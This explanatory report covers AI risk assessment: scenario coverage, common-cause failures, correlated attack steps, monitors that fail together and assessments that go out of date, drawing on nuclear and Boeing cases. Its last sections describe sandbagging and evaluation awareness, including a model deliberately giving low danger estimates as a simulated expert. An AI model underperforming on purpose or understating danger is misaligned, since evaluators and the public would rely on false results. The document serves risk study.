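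Stopping the test is an important action in a cyber evaluation. The analyst would ask who can stop it, how quickly they would learn that the model had contacted a real computer, and what damage the model could do before they acted. The analyst could ask these questions without knowing how the model might reach that computer. Jackson and colleagues list STPA among the techniques that Touzet and colleagues examined for use with AI. Because STPA does not estimate probabilities, an assessor would still have to score the scenarios it identifies.

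To compare these methods fairly, separate teams could apply them to the same AI system before anything goes wrong. The overlap between their lists would also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios they all missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that its 30 are about half of a total of 60. Together, the teams found 50, so about ten are missing. If the teams tend to miss the same scenarios, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

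### Safeguards against unlisted scenarios

A company may not need a complete list if its general safeguards work no matter what starts the accident. For example, a criticality alarm sounds no matter how the chain reaction began. US regulations require these alarms at nuclear fuel plants, and the NRC staff judged in 2000 that the Tokaimura accident was no worse than the accidents those plants already planned for. For AI, limiting which computers a system can reach and having a person who can shut it down would help in many scenarios that nobody has described.

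General safeguards reduce the harm from an incomplete list, but companies and regulators often use the list to decide which safeguards to have. Tokaimura had no alarm because the regulator had ruled out the kind of accident that happened there. At Columbia, inspectors found no barriers beyond the safeguards in the analysis. A filter that blocks malicious requests from the public would not help in a cyber evaluation, because the evaluators themselves ask the model to attack.

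A model with missing scenarios also undervalues general safeguards. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and prevents $600,000 of harm a year in the listed scenarios and another $2 million in unlisted ones. It is well worth buying, but the model counts only the $600,000, so the system appears to lose $400,000 a year. This is a good argument for requiring some safeguards regardless of the risk assessment's results, as US regulators do with criticality alarms.

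### Lower bounds on risk

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the possibility that many current AI risk models give only lower bounds on risk. Nobody can model every way advanced AI might cause harm, so each group of researchers chooses a small set of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues also note that there is no objective standard for when a set is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even for cyber attacks, which researchers have classified in detail. For loss of control, there are no historical cases to check a list against.

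An incomplete model gives a lower bound on the total, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Suppose a regulator's limit is $10 million a year. If the listed scenarios cost at least $12 million, the system exceeds the limit whatever else is missing. If they cost $6 million, the regulator does not know whether the total is above or below the limit.

The total for the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the system's total risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. Suppose an assessor makes cautious assumptions and estimates $12 million for scenarios that really cost $3 million, while the missing scenarios cost $4 million. The true total is $7 million, so the estimate is too high even though the list is incomplete. If the assessor does not know which error is larger, they cannot treat the total as either a lower or an upper bound.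 An assessor should use low estimates for the listed scenarios when trying to show that a system exceeds a limit, and a high estimate when trying to rule out a scenario.

Jackson and colleagues think that lower bounds can still be useful for comparing safeguards. This is true if the missing scenarios would not change the ranking. For example, a filter that prevents $3 million of harm in the listed scenarios ranks above limits on network access that prevent $2 million. The ranking reverses if the access limits also prevent $2 million of harm in unlisted scenarios and the filter prevents none.

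## Steps and safeguards that fail together

An assessor who has listed every important scenario can still get the probabilities badly wrong by treating related steps or safeguards as unrelated. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If the events are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), and the assessor can simply multiply the two separate probabilities.

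A common cause is one condition that makes several steps succeed, or several safeguards fail, together. The stolen password that opened both backups was one. A mistaken belief can also be a common cause. The spray and the liquid test at the Columbia plant shared no parts, but both relied on the belief that uranium would dissolve.

### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two identical safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Reliability engineers can correct this figure with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause disabling both. If Q is the total failure probability of one safeguard, then

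Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first term covers failures of that safeguard alone, and the second covers the common cause. Both safeguards fail if the common cause occurs or if each happens to fail by itself, so

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With a β of 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. The plant would lose both safeguards about 11 times as often as it would if they failed independently.

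More than 90% of these double failures come from the common cause, so a third identical safeguard would hardly help. It would lower the probability that every safeguard fails from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas if the three failed independently, that probability would be one in a million. Halving β would lower the probability that two safeguards both fail to about 0.0006.

When failures share a cause, one failure is also evidence of another. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that the probabilities of some events in a fault tree then depend on the state of others. In this example, an inspector who finds one safeguard broken should put the chance that the other is broken at 11%, not 1%.

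The beta factor treats every common cause as disabling the whole group. This makes no difference for two safeguards, but three safeguards can also fail in pairs. For its reactor models, the NRC uses alpha factors, which come from counting how many components failed in each recorded event. Suppose that out of 100 events in groups of three, 95 involved one component, three involved two and two involved all three. If each component fails 1% of the time, the NRC's formula gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ that all three fail. A beta factor from the same records would be 5% and give 5 × 10⁻⁴, because it treats every double failure as a triple one. According to the NRC's handbook, the beta factor is still useful where data is scarce or a simple method is enough.

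A β averaged over many plants may not suit a particular one. In *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent Failures*, O'Connor and Mosleh object that popular common-cause models ignore a system's specific defences and cover only identical components. An analyst who uses an industry average would give two generators in one basement the same β as two in separate watertight buildings.

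### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The plant's emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the 13 generators able to supply power. Many of the others were in basements. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry, but water disabled the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The flood also knocked out batteries at some of the reactors. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted.

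If each generator had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing 12 of them would be about 10⁻²³. A beta factor would have raised this figure enormously, but it would not have accounted for the common origin of the initiating event and the failure of the safeguards. The earthquake that cut off the grid also caused the tsunami.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its two generators both fail with the probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³ calculated above. Multiplying the two gives a total loss of power 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. If an earthquake and tsunami take out the grid and both generators once in 1,000 years, that adds 10⁻³ a year, about 18 times the first figure. A β estimated from worn parts and maintenance errors would not account for the tsunami. The analyst has to think of it and give it a separate scenario, which is easy to add to a scenario-level model.

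### Redundant controls in fuel plants

Adding scores on the fuel plants' risk index is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the method assumes independence unless the analyst corrects for dependence. The NRC requires an index of −5 or lower for an accident sequence to count as "highly unlikely" under this method. Suppose an initiating event scores −1 and two identical automatic controls would each score −2 alone. The treatment of the second control then decides whether the sequence passes:

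| Treatment of the second control | Calculation | Index | Highly unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | −1 − 2 − 2 | −5 | Yes |
| 10% of failures shared | −1 − 2 − 1 | −4 | No |
| No credit | −1 − 2 | −3 | No |

With a β of 10%, the second control is worth only one point because it also fails in about one in ten cases where the first has failed. According to the NRC staff's 2010 comparison, plants' methods ranged from giving the second control no credit to applying a dependency factor like this one. The original guidance on the risk index didn't recommend an explicit correction, but the staff added guidance after early questions about independence. The comparison also warns that analysts may overlook links between human errors, because integrated safety analyses don't model those errors in detail. For example, a supervisor who trusts an operator may sign off a measurement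 without checking it.

Fuel plants also rely on an older rule, the double contingency principle. A process should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes" in its conditions before a criticality accident is possible. For example, a plant might limit both the amount of uranium in a container and the amount of water that can reach it. An accident would then require both limits to fail, the second before anyone corrected the first.

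US regulations require designers of new fuel facilities and processes to follow the double contingency principle, according to an NRC guidance note, and many existing plants have committed to it in their licences. In an early version of its guidance for reviewers, the NRC accepted double contingency as one definition of "highly unlikely", as long as the safeguards had enough redundancy, independence and safety margin, so a plant could meet the "highly unlikely" standard without calculating a probability.

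The principle requires independence but doesn't guarantee it. A flood that wets uranium and washes it into one place would breach both limits at once. Under the guidance, plants should disclose shared power supplies and similar links. This helps reveal dependencies between pieces of equipment, but would be less likely to reveal a mistaken belief that two safeguards both rely on, like the one at Columbia.

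The NRC staff note that fuel plants seldom use identical backups, whereas the same AI model can help with every step of an AI-enabled attack.

### One AI model in four steps

Suppose an attack has four steps, and AI models succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

Now suppose the model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model succeeds 90% of the time on every step, and a weak one 10%. Each step still has an average success rate of 50%, but the attack now succeeds

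½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

of the time, more than five times the independent figure. The strong model completes the attack 65.6% of the time, while the weak one almost never does. With ten steps instead of four, the independent calculation gives 0.1% and the correct figure is 17.4%.

The difference arises because success at one step is evidence that the model is strong. Before the attack, the chance that it is strong is 50%. After it completes the first step, that chance rises to 90%, so the model's probability of completing the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The probability rises to 89% for the third step and almost 90% for the fourth. Multiplying the probabilities for all four steps gives 32.8% again.

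Even a weak correlation can matter. The table keeps each step's average at 50% and changes only the gap between the two models:

| Strong model, each step | Weak model, each step | Correlation between any two steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 12.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 32.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 50% |

A correlation of only 0.16 doubles the risk. The last row reaches the upper limit set by the least probable step.

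Correlation can also lower the estimate. If attackers need only one of two routes to work, and each works half the time, they have a 75% chance if the routes are independent. With the 90% and 10% models, the chance is 59%, because a model that fails on one route will probably fail on the other. Murray and colleagues assume that alternative routes are independent, so this part of their method may overstate the risk. Success at one step may also make success at another less likely. A group that breaks in quickly might make more noise and be easier to catch, in which case multiplying the two averages would overstate its chances.

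### How closely related are the skills?

An AI model's skills are likely to be correlated, because the same training produces all of them and many tasks draw on the same abilities, such as writing code, following a long plan and noticing mistakes. An improvement in one of these abilities could help at every step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues consider capabilities "likely highly correlated" across the steps of a scenario, but they support this with an example about malicious software rather than measured correlations.

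Benchmark scores provide some indirect evidence, since models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others. But a comparison that includes both small, old models and large, new ones will show a strong correlation almost automatically, because the new ones are better at nearly everything. An assessor choosing between two of today's best models needs to know whether their remaining differences are also correlated, and a high correlation across the whole group doesn't show that they are.

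A correlation between scores also differs from a correlation between the steps of a real attack, because whether a step succeeds depends on the attackers and the target as well as the AI model. A company with poor monitoring may also have poor backups, which would link two steps even if the model's skills at them were unrelated. But if every target had excellent defences against one step, a better model might do better at the other steps without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

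The most useful evidence would come from testing the same models on each step separately and then on the whole attack. If the models complete the attack much more often than the product of their scores on the separate steps would predict, the steps are correlated. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Such a test accounts for links between steps without anyone having to estimate them, but the result applies only to networks and attackers like those in the test.

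### Correcting the chain

The simplest correction is to add one variable for the model's general capability, as the example with strong and weak models did. Murray and colleagues suggest a similar approach for shared causes such as an attacker's skill. When the cause is unknown, they suggest a copula, a mathematical function that links several events without changing their individual probabilities. They left both methods out of their cyber example to keep it simple.

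The method already includes part of the correction. Experts estimate the probability of each step given the hardest benchmark task the AI system can solve. This works much like a capability variable, because the assessor multiplies probabilities for a system of known ability instead of averages over strong and weak systems. The scenario also specifies the type of attacker and target. Some causes shared between steps remain, since two systems with the same score can differ in other skills, and groups within one category of attacker can differ widely.

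Evaluators can also use a capability variable to decide when a test is worth running. In the example, the best estimate before testing is 32.8%. A test that reveals whether the model is strong or weak would raise the estimate to about 66% or lower it to nearly zero. The 6.25% figure, which assumes independence, is badly wrong in either case.

Alternatively, the assessor can ask experts for conditional probabilities, as Murray and colleagues do. These can be multiplied without a correlation parameter, but the experts must remember that earlier successes are evidence about the attackers. In the example, the correct probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%. An expert who adjusts too little might give 50%, 60%, 65% and 70%, which would give the attack only a 13.7% chance of success. An assessor who takes the last three figures from separate tests of all models makes a bigger mistake, because those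 tests include models that would have failed at the first step.

Assessors can also count the same dependence twice. The NRC's handbook describes reactor models that put one component in several overlapping common-cause groups, partly to avoid underestimating the risk. This can overstate how often components fail together. An assessor could make a similar mistake by asking for conditional probabilities that already allow for an AI model's strength, and then raising them again with a capability variable.

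If nobody can estimate the correlation between steps, the assessor can report bounds on the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The upper bound is the lowest success probability of any step. The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, or zero if the result is negative. For four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the bounds are 60% and 90%, which may be narrow enough for a decision. If each step succeeds half the time, the bounds are 0% and 50%, which probably won't help anyone decide whether to release a model.

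### Safeguards that use different AI models

A company can reduce the correlation between safeguard failures, not just estimate it. Suppose a model's refusal training lets through 1% of harmful requests, and a monitor built on a copy of the same model also misses 1%. If half of these failures are shared, about 0.5% of harmful requests get past both, 50 times the rate if the failures were independent. If a different kind of monitor has the same failure rate but shares only 10% of its failures with the model, the figure falls to about 0.11%.

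Buying the monitor from another company may not be enough. The NRC's handbook notes that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design, and describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. Some of the plant's backup pumps for cooling water ran on electric motors and others on steam turbines, so one problem with the power source would not stop them all. But the packing, which seals a pump's shaft, failed in pumps of both kinds. Two AI monitors from different companies could similarly share training data or depend on the same incomplete record of what users did.

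A safeguard that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement, such as a limit on which computers the model being evaluated can reach, is less likely to share an AI monitor's weaknesses. The two could still fail from a common cause, such as an employee with administrator access switching off both.

Developers can measure some of this overlap directly by sending 10,000 harmful requests through two filters and counting how many get past both. If each filter misses 100 requests and the misses are independent, about one request should get past both. If 40 do, the filters fail together 40 times as often as expected. A developer could run this test in a day, whereas reactor operators need years of records to observe joint failures. The result might not hold once attackers start looking for requests that get past both filters.

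### The case against correlation parameters

Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can introduce new parameters that are too uncertain for the modelling to be useful. The NRC's handbook reaches the same kind of conclusion about similar parts in different kinds of equipment. After the Sequoyah case, some reactor models included a common-cause failure for the shared parts of motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. But the records for 2006 to 2020 contain no further cases affecting both kinds of pump. The handbook advises against including such failures explicitly, because with so little data the added uncertainty probably outweighs the benefit. It still tells analysts to treat the possible underestimate of risk as an uncertainty in their results.

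That advice makes sense for a rare link between parts of otherwise different machines. It's a weaker argument for leaving correlation out of an AI model, because multiplying separate averages sets the correlation to zero. In the example with two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, suppose the assessor knows only that β is between 1% and 30%. The probability that both fail is then between 0.02% and 0.30%, a fifteenfold range. Assuming independence gives 0.01%, which is below the whole range.

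The assessor may not need to narrow the range for β. If the company can accept both safeguards failing 0.5% of the time, any β up to 30% is acceptable. If its limit is 0.05%, β is acceptable only up to about 4%, and the company has to test the two safeguards together or add one that is less likely to fail with them.

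## Assessments that go out of date

An assessment can list the right scenarios, allow for shared causes and still be wrong a few months later. Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against defences the modeller assumes are in place. A snapshot can go out of date when somebody changes the system, when people respond to the system or its safeguards, or when conditions elsewhere change.

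### A stronger function with the same hazard rating

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and at steep angles to the airflow they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added an automatic function, MCAS, which brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft set off MCAS. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

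The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how Boeing assessed this hazard. In late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, Boeing tested an unwanted activation in a simulator and rated it "major", two classes below "catastrophic". In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds.

Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change. Pilots in the simulator rated the larger movement at low speed as "minor". The rating at high speed had been more severe, and the limit there had barely changed, so the overall rating stayed at "major". Boeing also kept its assumptions that pilots would recognise the problem easily, act immediately and follow the procedures they had learned, without needing exceptional skill or strength.

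These assumptions failed on the accident flights. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing's tests moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor fault that caused the movement. On the real flights, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to interpret several problems at once. According to Malaysiakini, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but two crews took about eight. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. On the first flight that crashed, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

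The higher limit made slow reactions more dangerous. On that flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, at a quarter of a degree per second if it covered the full 2.5 degrees. At that rate, the old limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the movement after 2.4 seconds, whether the pilot reacted in three seconds or eight. Under the new limit, the stabilizer would move 0.75 degrees in three seconds and 2 degrees in eight. Slow reactions alone don't explain the crashes, however, because Boeing's simulator pilots could recover even after a full movement.

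According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the "major" hazard rating did not require backup features such as a second sensor, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The committee also cites an international panel of regulators that found Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the expanded function.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of the change many times. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes a US inspector general's finding that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it but key certification engineers did not. Both accounts can be true, since telling some people at an agency does not update the documents that others use. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, one of its pilots asked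 the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

An AI company could make a similar mistake when it gives a system more freedom to act. Suppose an AI system proposes 20 commands a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a human reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones. A harmful command gets through about once every 500 days. After an update, the system proposes 500 commands a day. An assessor who changes only that number would expect a harmful command to get through every 20 days. But a reviewer with 25 times as much to read might miss half of the harmful ones, and one would then get through every four days.

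### Attackers who change route

When a company blocks the way in that attackers were using, they look for another, whereas strengthening a valve does not make the pump beside it fail more often.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year on a group of companies. They make 60 by email, of which 20% succeed, and 40 through software flaws, of which 15% succeed. That gives 12 + 6 = 18 successful attacks, each costing $100,000. A new filter would cut the success rate by email from 20% to 2%. If a share *m* of the email attempts then moves to software flaws, the number of successful attacks is

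60(1 − *m*) × 0.02 + (40 + 60*m*) × 0.15 = 7.2 + 7.8*m*

| Email attempts that move | Successful attacks per year | Attacks prevented | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 10.8 | $1.08 million |
| Half | 11.1 | 6.9 | $690,000 |
| All | 15 | 3 | $300,000 |

An assessor who scores the two routes separately gets the first row, because nothing in the email scenario affects the number of attempts in the other scenario. If all the attackers switch to the other route, that estimate of the filter's benefit is 3.6 times too high.

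The companies may not need to predict exactly how many attackers will move. If the filter costs $500,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as *m* is below about 74%. Some attackers may also give up, or be worse at exploiting software flaws than at writing emails, in which case the filter would prevent more attacks than the formula implies. But AI probably makes switching easier, since one model can both write convincing emails and search for software flaws.

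The error nearly disappears if the companies protect both routes. Suppose a second safeguard cuts the success rate through software flaws from 15% to 1.5%. Scoring the safeguards separately gives an estimate of 1.8 successful attacks a year. Even if every attacker chose email, now the easier route, there would be only two. Separate scores can therefore be badly wrong about each safeguard alone and still be accurate for a set of safeguards that covers every route.

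### Event trees for terrorism

The US government faced this problem when it assessed the risk of bioterrorism. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment used event trees, including for terrorists' decisions, such as which disease to use. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected the assessment's faults. One objection was that the method treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities, although terrorists can choose their methods after seeing the defences.

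The critics' argument is strongest when the assessment influences the defences. If a government protects the targets at the top of its list, an attacker who can see the new protection has a reason to choose a target lower on the list. The old probabilities would then be wrong because the government acted on them.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment replied that analysts can combine it with other methods. They can use a model of the attackers' aims, money and knowledge to estimate the probability that the attackers choose each route, then use an event tree to work out what happens along it. This is a good answer if the analysts recalculate the attackers' choices for each proposed defence. It also uses the event tree where it works best, since whether a backup works or a disease spreads depends much less on anyone's strategy than the choice of route does. But analysts may have little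 evidence about what attackers want or what they know.

### A baseline that moves

An assessment can also go out of date when neither the system nor its attackers have changed. A yearly update of a nuclear fuel plant's integrated safety analysis is often enough for many of the facts in it, because uranium behaves the same way from year to year.

AI changes faster. On the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, a yearly update would miss about seven changes of leader. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, but attackers may be able to use it instead of a system that a company has already assessed, even though the assessed system itself has not changed.

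In the earlier network attack, the AI system raised the chance of getting in from 20% to 40%, and the yearly cost of the worst outcome from $500,000 to $1 million. Suppose someone then publishes a free model that lets groups get in 35% of the time. The baseline rises to $875,000, and the first system's uplift falls to $125,000. A company that still reports an uplift of $500,000 overstates its contribution fourfold. Anyone who still uses the old baseline greatly underestimates the risk that would remain if the company withdrew its system.

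Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders adapt both from month to month and during a single attack, which can last for weeks. They doubt that one representative attack can describe the risk over even a year.

### Reassessing after important events

Touzet and colleagues want AI risk models to change as evaluation results, incidents and findings from deliberate attempts to break the system come in. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally preferred to do it when the evidence changes instead of relying only on a calendar. Possible triggers include:

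- the release of a much more capable AI model;
- a new kind of attack campaign;
- new results from a capability evaluation;
- evidence that a central assumption is false.

During tests in 2026, AI models reached real organisations' computers. These incidents would have met the last of the conditions above for any assessment that assumed tests were harmless.

A fixed schedule can leave an assessment out of date during rapid change and require unnecessary work when little has changed. Triggers avoid this, but somebody has to decide which changes are important enough to require a new assessment, and a company may prefer to describe a change as minor. The House committee found a 2013 Boeing email that warned of "greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing instead presented it as an addition to an existing function. An outside evaluator, or a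 rule written in advance, would make it harder for a company to play down a change.

Small changes can also add up without setting off a trigger. If a company makes ten updates that each raise an attack's chance of success by 5%, the chance rises by 63%, yet a trigger set at 10% per update would never go off. The company can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the previous version.

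The main drawback is repeated work. If a full assessment takes two months and a trigger occurs every seven weeks, the assessors will never catch up. Workshop participants already worried that the people who build risk models and run evaluations have too few resources to keep pace. Assessors could save effort by rechecking only the estimates that the new evidence affects, but they would first have to identify those estimates.

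### Tracking assumptions

To help keep assessments up to date, Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, along with the evidence for them and the assessors' confidence. When new information arrives, the people maintaining the model can look up which numbers depend on it.

For MCAS, such a record might have included these entries, based on events in the House committee's report:

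| Assumption | What cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| MCAS moves the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees | In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees |
| Pilots react immediately | In November 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic" |
| Pilots can correct the movement by readjusting the stabilizer | In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to do so |

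Boeing had much of this information. From 2015 it included the ten-second result in an internal document, which it had updated six times by 2018. It never gave the result to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. Boeing's experts also discussed whether a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and decided that pilots would cope. A record of assumptions is therefore not enough unless somebody who did not make the original judgement sees the contrary evidence and has the authority to reopen the assessment.

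For AI, the evidence would come from threat reports, incident databases and logs of how customers use a model. AI companies hold these logs, so outsiders can check many of the assumptions only if the companies share confidential data.

Tracking every assumption would also take a lot of staff time, since a model with nine scenarios and ten estimates in each has 90 numbers to maintain. Assessors could concentrate on assumptions that might reverse a decision. In the example with two routes, the decision to buy the filter depends on fewer than 74% of email attempts moving to the other route, so the companies could review the decision once they see half of them move.

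### Modelling the change itself

An assessor can instead include time in the model. Suppose a tenth of the remaining email attackers switch to software flaws each month. After *n* months, the share that has moved is

*m* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The filter at first prevents 10.8 attacks a year. This rate falls to 7.1 after six months and 5.2 after a year. The filter's benefit falls below its cost after about 13 months, which gives the assessment an expiry date that a static model could not provide.

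That date depends on a guess about how quickly attackers switch, so adding time to the model also adds an uncertain parameter. If 30% of the remaining attackers switch each month, the filter stops being worth using in less than four months.

A simulation of attackers and defenders as separate agents could include attackers with different skills and budgets, and could reveal a shift that the modeller did not expect. But the modeller still has to write the rules by which the simulated attackers choose, and errors in those rules would make the simulated shifts wrong. The extra work is easiest to justify when a decision depends on how people will respond and data on past responses exists.

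### Margins for future capability

A company can also leave room for improvements that it expects before the next assessment. A simple version is

margin = expected increase per month × months until the next assessment

In the earlier example, the risk became unacceptable when groups using the AI system could get into a network 30% of the time. If their success rate rises by one percentage point a month and the company reassesses every six months, it needs a margin of six points and should act at 24%. If it reassessed every three months, it could wait until 27%.

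The drawback is that the company restricts some systems still below the limit. If it reassesses every six months and the figure rises by two points a month, the company must act at 18%. Groups already get in 20% of the time without AI, so no system could pass. The company would have to assess more often or add safeguards that keep the risk acceptable as the system improves.

A margin also depends on fairly steady progress. Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements in AI can shift risks suddenly. A jump of ten points in one month would exceed the six-point margin. A trigger for reassessment could catch such a jump if the company tests each new version before release. It would not help with a version whose weights the company has already published, because other people can improve their copies without telling the company.

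## Where the numbers come from and how they can be checked

Updating an assessment helps only if its initial numbers were reasonable. Many of the numbers in an AI risk model start as test scores, which experts use their judgement to convert into probabilities. Both the tests and the experts' judgements can introduce errors.

### From a test score to a probability

Suppose an AI system can solve the third of five increasingly difficult hacking tasks, but not the fourth (the numbers here are invented). Murray and colleagues' method uses that result as the key risk indicator for one step of an attack, such as getting into a company's network. An expert has already estimated how often a criminal group would complete the step with help from a system whose hardest solved task is the first, second, third, fourth or fifth: 20%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 60%. The model therefore uses 35% for this step.

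The expert is also 80% confident that the true figure is between 20% and 55%. To represent this, the modellers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. Its height at *x* is proportional to

*x*^(a − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(b − 1)

With a = 4.5 and b = 7.5, the curve peaks at 35% and has 80% of its area between 20% and 55%. Its average is a / (a + b), or 37.5%, slightly higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends further above that guess than below it. The simulation then draws values from this curve and from the curves for the other steps.

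The curve describes what the expert believes and adds no evidence about real attacks. If the true figure is 5% and the expert believes otherwise, drawing more values from the curve will not reveal the mistake.

### The IDEA protocol

To collect the estimates, Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question and answers it alone.
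2. The experts discuss their answers and reasons as a group.
3. Each expert answers again, in private.
4. The researchers combine the second set of answers.

Experts answer alone first so that the most confident speaker doesn't set everyone's starting point. The private second round lets them correct misunderstandings without having to agree with the group. They also choose the confidence level for their own ranges, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

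Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their ransomware model, and nine took part. Superforecasters led the discussion. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as if the AI system's ability made no difference.

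The researchers also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. A high correlation would not have shown that an expert was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

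A second check tested whether the review of the baseline figures would catch errors. The researchers gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and small errors would be harder to spot than large ones.

### Simulated experts

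This procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work per risk model, so Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Each was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering as a different invented professional.

In earlier tests, the simulated experts distinguished hard hacking tasks from easy ones and responded sensibly when the researchers made the attackers or the defenders stronger. Their estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts, but not those of a second. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower than the human experts'.

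Multiplying the estimates together makes such gaps larger. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 40% below the human figures, their total is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of the human total. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable system. This is probably a mistake, since the researchers had told them that a system able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too.

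Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that the method is circular, because it uses AI models to estimate the danger of AI models. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the estimator and the system whose score on the Cybench benchmark defined the best AI of the time. A model may share blind spots with the systems it assesses, and a more capable one might deliberately give low estimates. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude did so, and its estimates resembled those of the more cautious human experts.

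Using another company's model would only partly answer the objection, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Human experts who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues recommend using simulated experts alongside them. They also recommend testing the combined results against outside evidence.

### Tests that understate ability

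Every estimate in the cyber models assumes that the benchmark scores are accurate. A score can be too low because the testers didn't get the system to perform as well as it can, or because the system performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is easier for a system that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop listed evaluation awareness among their concerns about benchmark data.

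Murray and colleagues call such an error a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk, since the estimates for every scenario that uses the score would be too low at once. Suppose three scenarios each cost $2 million a year if a score is accurate and $6 million if it is too low, and there is a 20% chance that it is too low. The chance that all three cost $6 million is 20% if they share a test, but only 0.8% if each uses a separate test and the errors are independent. The expected total is $8.4 million either way.

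Evaluation awareness could also affect the simulated experts. A model that recognised a safety evaluation might do worse on the hacking tasks and, when asked to act as an expert, give lower estimates of the danger. Both errors would make the risk look lower, and the agreement between score and estimate would look like confirmation.

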